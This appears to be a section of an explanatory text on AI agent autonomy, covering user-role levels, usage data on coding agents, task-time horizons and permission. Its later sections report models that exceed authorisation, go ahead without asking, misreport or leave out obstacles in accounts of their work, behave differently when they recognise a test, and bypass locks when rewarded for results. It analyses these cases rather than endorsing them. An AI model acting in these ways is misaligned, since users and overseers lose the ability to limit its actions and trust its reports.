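Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues applied their distinction between self-sufficiency and self-directedness to software as well as to robots. They used their four-corner chart to design the Blocks World experiment, in which the machine was a program without a body. The AI agents of the mid-2020s are more general programs. Developers build them around large language models and give them tools for tasks such as browsing the web, running code and sending messages.

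### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. They start from a robotics definition of autonomy, the ability to operate for a long period without a human operator, and change it to the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. This moves the definition from the self-sufficiency axis to the self-directedness axis, because it now describes a decision rather than an ability.

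Their five levels are named after the role left to the user. To show that the level is a choice, they keep the model, its tools and the request the same throughout. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches, summarizes reports and completes code | Plans and directs the whole job |
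| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share of the tasks | Edits the plan, keeps some tasks and can take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does the research, and asks for preferences and advice | Pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4. Approver | Decides nearly everything, but asks for passwords and for consent to consequential actions | Supplies what is missing, and approves or refuses |
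| 5. Observer | Does everything and works around obstacles | Reads a log and can switch the agent off |

Developers can make part of this choice in a few sentences of instructions. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes OpenAI's guide to a model it released in November 2026. The guide suggests telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to check before it does anything destructive. A developer who wanted a collaborator could give the same model different instructions.

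The names of the levels can mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents Feng and colleagues' levels alongside an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues. "Consultant" refers to the AI at level 2 of the earlier scale, but to the user at level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale.

Like the older levels of automation, each role combines several things: who plans, how often the agent asks, and whether the user can take over. A programmer who lets her agent act without asking, but watches it and can interrupt, has an approver's workload and a collaborator's power to intervene.

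*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. This makes sense for agents with the same tools, but risk also depends on which tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator may do little harm even with nobody supervising it, while one with access to a company's bank account needs strict controls even at a low level. Feng and colleagues therefore distinguish an agent's autonomy from its "agency", its capacity to form an intention and act on it, which its tools limit.

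One proposed way to measure autonomy is to run an agent on a set of tasks with no help, then add more user involvement in each round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. This measures how much involvement the agent needs, which may differ from how much freedom it has. One agent may fail alone because it cannot solve the problem, and another because its developer told it to wait for approval. Both could succeed once a user joined in and receive the same autonomy level. Evaluators would have to use the record of each intervention to tell the two agents apart.

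### What people let a coding agent do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how much freedom people give agents at work. The company analysed millions of interactions from two sources. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. It also sampled 998,481 individual actions from its public API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, but it could not link those actions into sessions.

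Claude Code asks its user to approve each action unless she changes the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

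Rates of automatic approval and interruption can rise together because people change how they supervise. A user who checks every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she turns on automatic approval, interrupting becomes her main way of stopping a mistake.

If sessions are equally long and interruptions depend only on the approval setting, this change could explain the whole increase only if people interrupted about 1 per cent of turns when approving by hand and 21 per cent when approving automatically. The overall rate would then be 5 per cent with 20 per cent of sessions on automatic approval (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21), and 9 per cent with 40 per cent (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 21). If the real gap is smaller, something else must contribute, such as experienced users taking on harder work, which Anthropic considers possible. People who disliked the agent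 may also have given up before their 750th session, so the figures do not show how much any one person changed.

Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. Part of its evidence is that the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily rather than jumping with each new model, so better models were probably not the only cause. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

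Turn length is weak evidence that users withhold freedom from agents, though the inference is plausible. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and many of those jobs may have been small. A faster model also finishes sooner. Some turns ended because the agent stopped to ask for clarification, which it did more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. To find under-reliance, researchers would need cases in which a user held back an agent that would have succeeded.

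The same records show only that users rely on the agent, not whether their trust is well calibrated. One user may turn on automatic approval after months of checking the agent's work, and another because she is tired of clicking. Interruptions are also ambiguous. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent of them supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent came from people who already had enough help to continue alone. To measure calibration, researchers would have to ask users how often they expected the agent to succeed, then have someone independent check both the work they let through and the work they stopped.

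On the API, people appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may supervise least closely where mistakes are hardest to find. Only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible, which makes light supervision less worrying in most cases. However, Claude made these classifications, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic sells the agents, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that customers could let them do more.

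### Task length is not permission

METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours. Anthropic contrasted this estimate with its longest turns, which lasted about 42 minutes. The two figures measure different things, and Anthropic acknowledges that they are not directly comparable.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR makes such estimates. METR mostly pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks, normally six times each, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The five hours are therefore a person's working time, and an agent that succeeds usually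 finishes several times faster.

The horizon depends greatly on the success rate chosen. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies METR's data, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent and about 70 minutes at 80 per cent. Neither rate would be high enough for many jobs, or even for the inspection robot to photograph gauges on its own.

In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) warns that people cannot delegate every task shorter than the 50 per cent horizon, because some are worth automating only at success rates of 98 per cent or more. Extending the curve through the two figures for Claude Opus 4.6 would put its 98 per cent horizon at about one minute, but that estimate is too uncertain to use. In March, METR (2026) reported that reasonable alternative curves could double the 80 per cent horizons of recent models, and horizons at higher success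 rates depend even more on the curve's shape. Measuring a 99 per cent horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length.

An average success rate also doesn't show which tasks are safe to hand over. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. To delegate the first group with some confidence, a user would need to recognize those tasks, not just know the 50 per cent figure. Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR's January note puts them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, and gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

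A time horizon thus measures self-sufficiency on a particular set of tasks. It does not measure how much a model is allowed to do, which can differ greatly between two companies using the same model, or how much harm a failure would do. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks.

### Acting beyond permission

The chart has a single axis for freedom, so it does not separate the freedom people grant a machine from the freedom it takes. OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026 partly because the two differed. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, GPT-6.1 Astra was better than the company's earlier models at finishing demanding work without human help. But it was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and had not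 done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might have been unsafe.

In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". OpenAI's decision to withhold it was not under-reliance in the usual sense, because nobody doubted that the model could do the work. Users would have had good reason to trust its competence, but less reason to trust it to stay within their limits.

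Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing it from becoming "lazy" when it meets an obstacle. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a budget in a locked file. The agent could give up, ask for access, or try to bypass the lock. If its developers reward it only for finished budgets, it may learn to bypass the lock, and a test that counts finished budgets will record this as an improvement.

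Developers therefore need to test for this separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards used in its released version, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but one test does not show that a model will respect every limit in ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that models may recognize a test and behave differently in it. In one comparison, models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in similar test cases, so a test can make a model look worse than it is as well as better.

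OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's safety report, which says the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and it showed more signs of recognizing tests. The omissions also matter for permission, because a user who does not know that a file was locked has no reason to ask how the agent got into it.

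### When an agent's reach changes at once

A robot's physical limits often reinforce the rules it works under. The inspection robot could not climb to the upper gallery even if no rule forbade it. A software agent's access can change as soon as someone gives it a password. The password may give it both the ability and the permission to act, so a manager who thinks she is only making the agent more useful may also be widening its authority.

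Some changes to a robot are just as quick, such as unlocking a storeroom door. But a robot can enter only one room at a time, while an agent may be able to act on thousands of records before anyone looks. Suppose an agent summarizes customer records, gets one in a hundred wrong, and a person corrects its mistakes. If she then lets it edit the records directly, at 200 a minute and with the same error rate, it will damage about 20 in the ten minutes before she checks. The same error rate can now do more harm, so the agent's good performance with read-only access is poor evidence that it should be allowed to edit.

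Feng and colleagues account for this in their proposal for autonomy certificates. An independent body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to reapply. Reapplying could be slow for agents whose tools change every week, although the researchers would allow a faster review for minor updates.

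People can also reduce an agent's reach quickly. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after a series of security incidents and resumed it only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Like a locked door, cutting off access does not depend on the model's obedience. But it works only if it closes every route, and it cannot recall a message the agent has already sent.

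A software agent has one advantage over a robot in earning permission. A developer can copy a database, let the agent edit the copy unsupervised, and count its mistakes before giving it access to the original.
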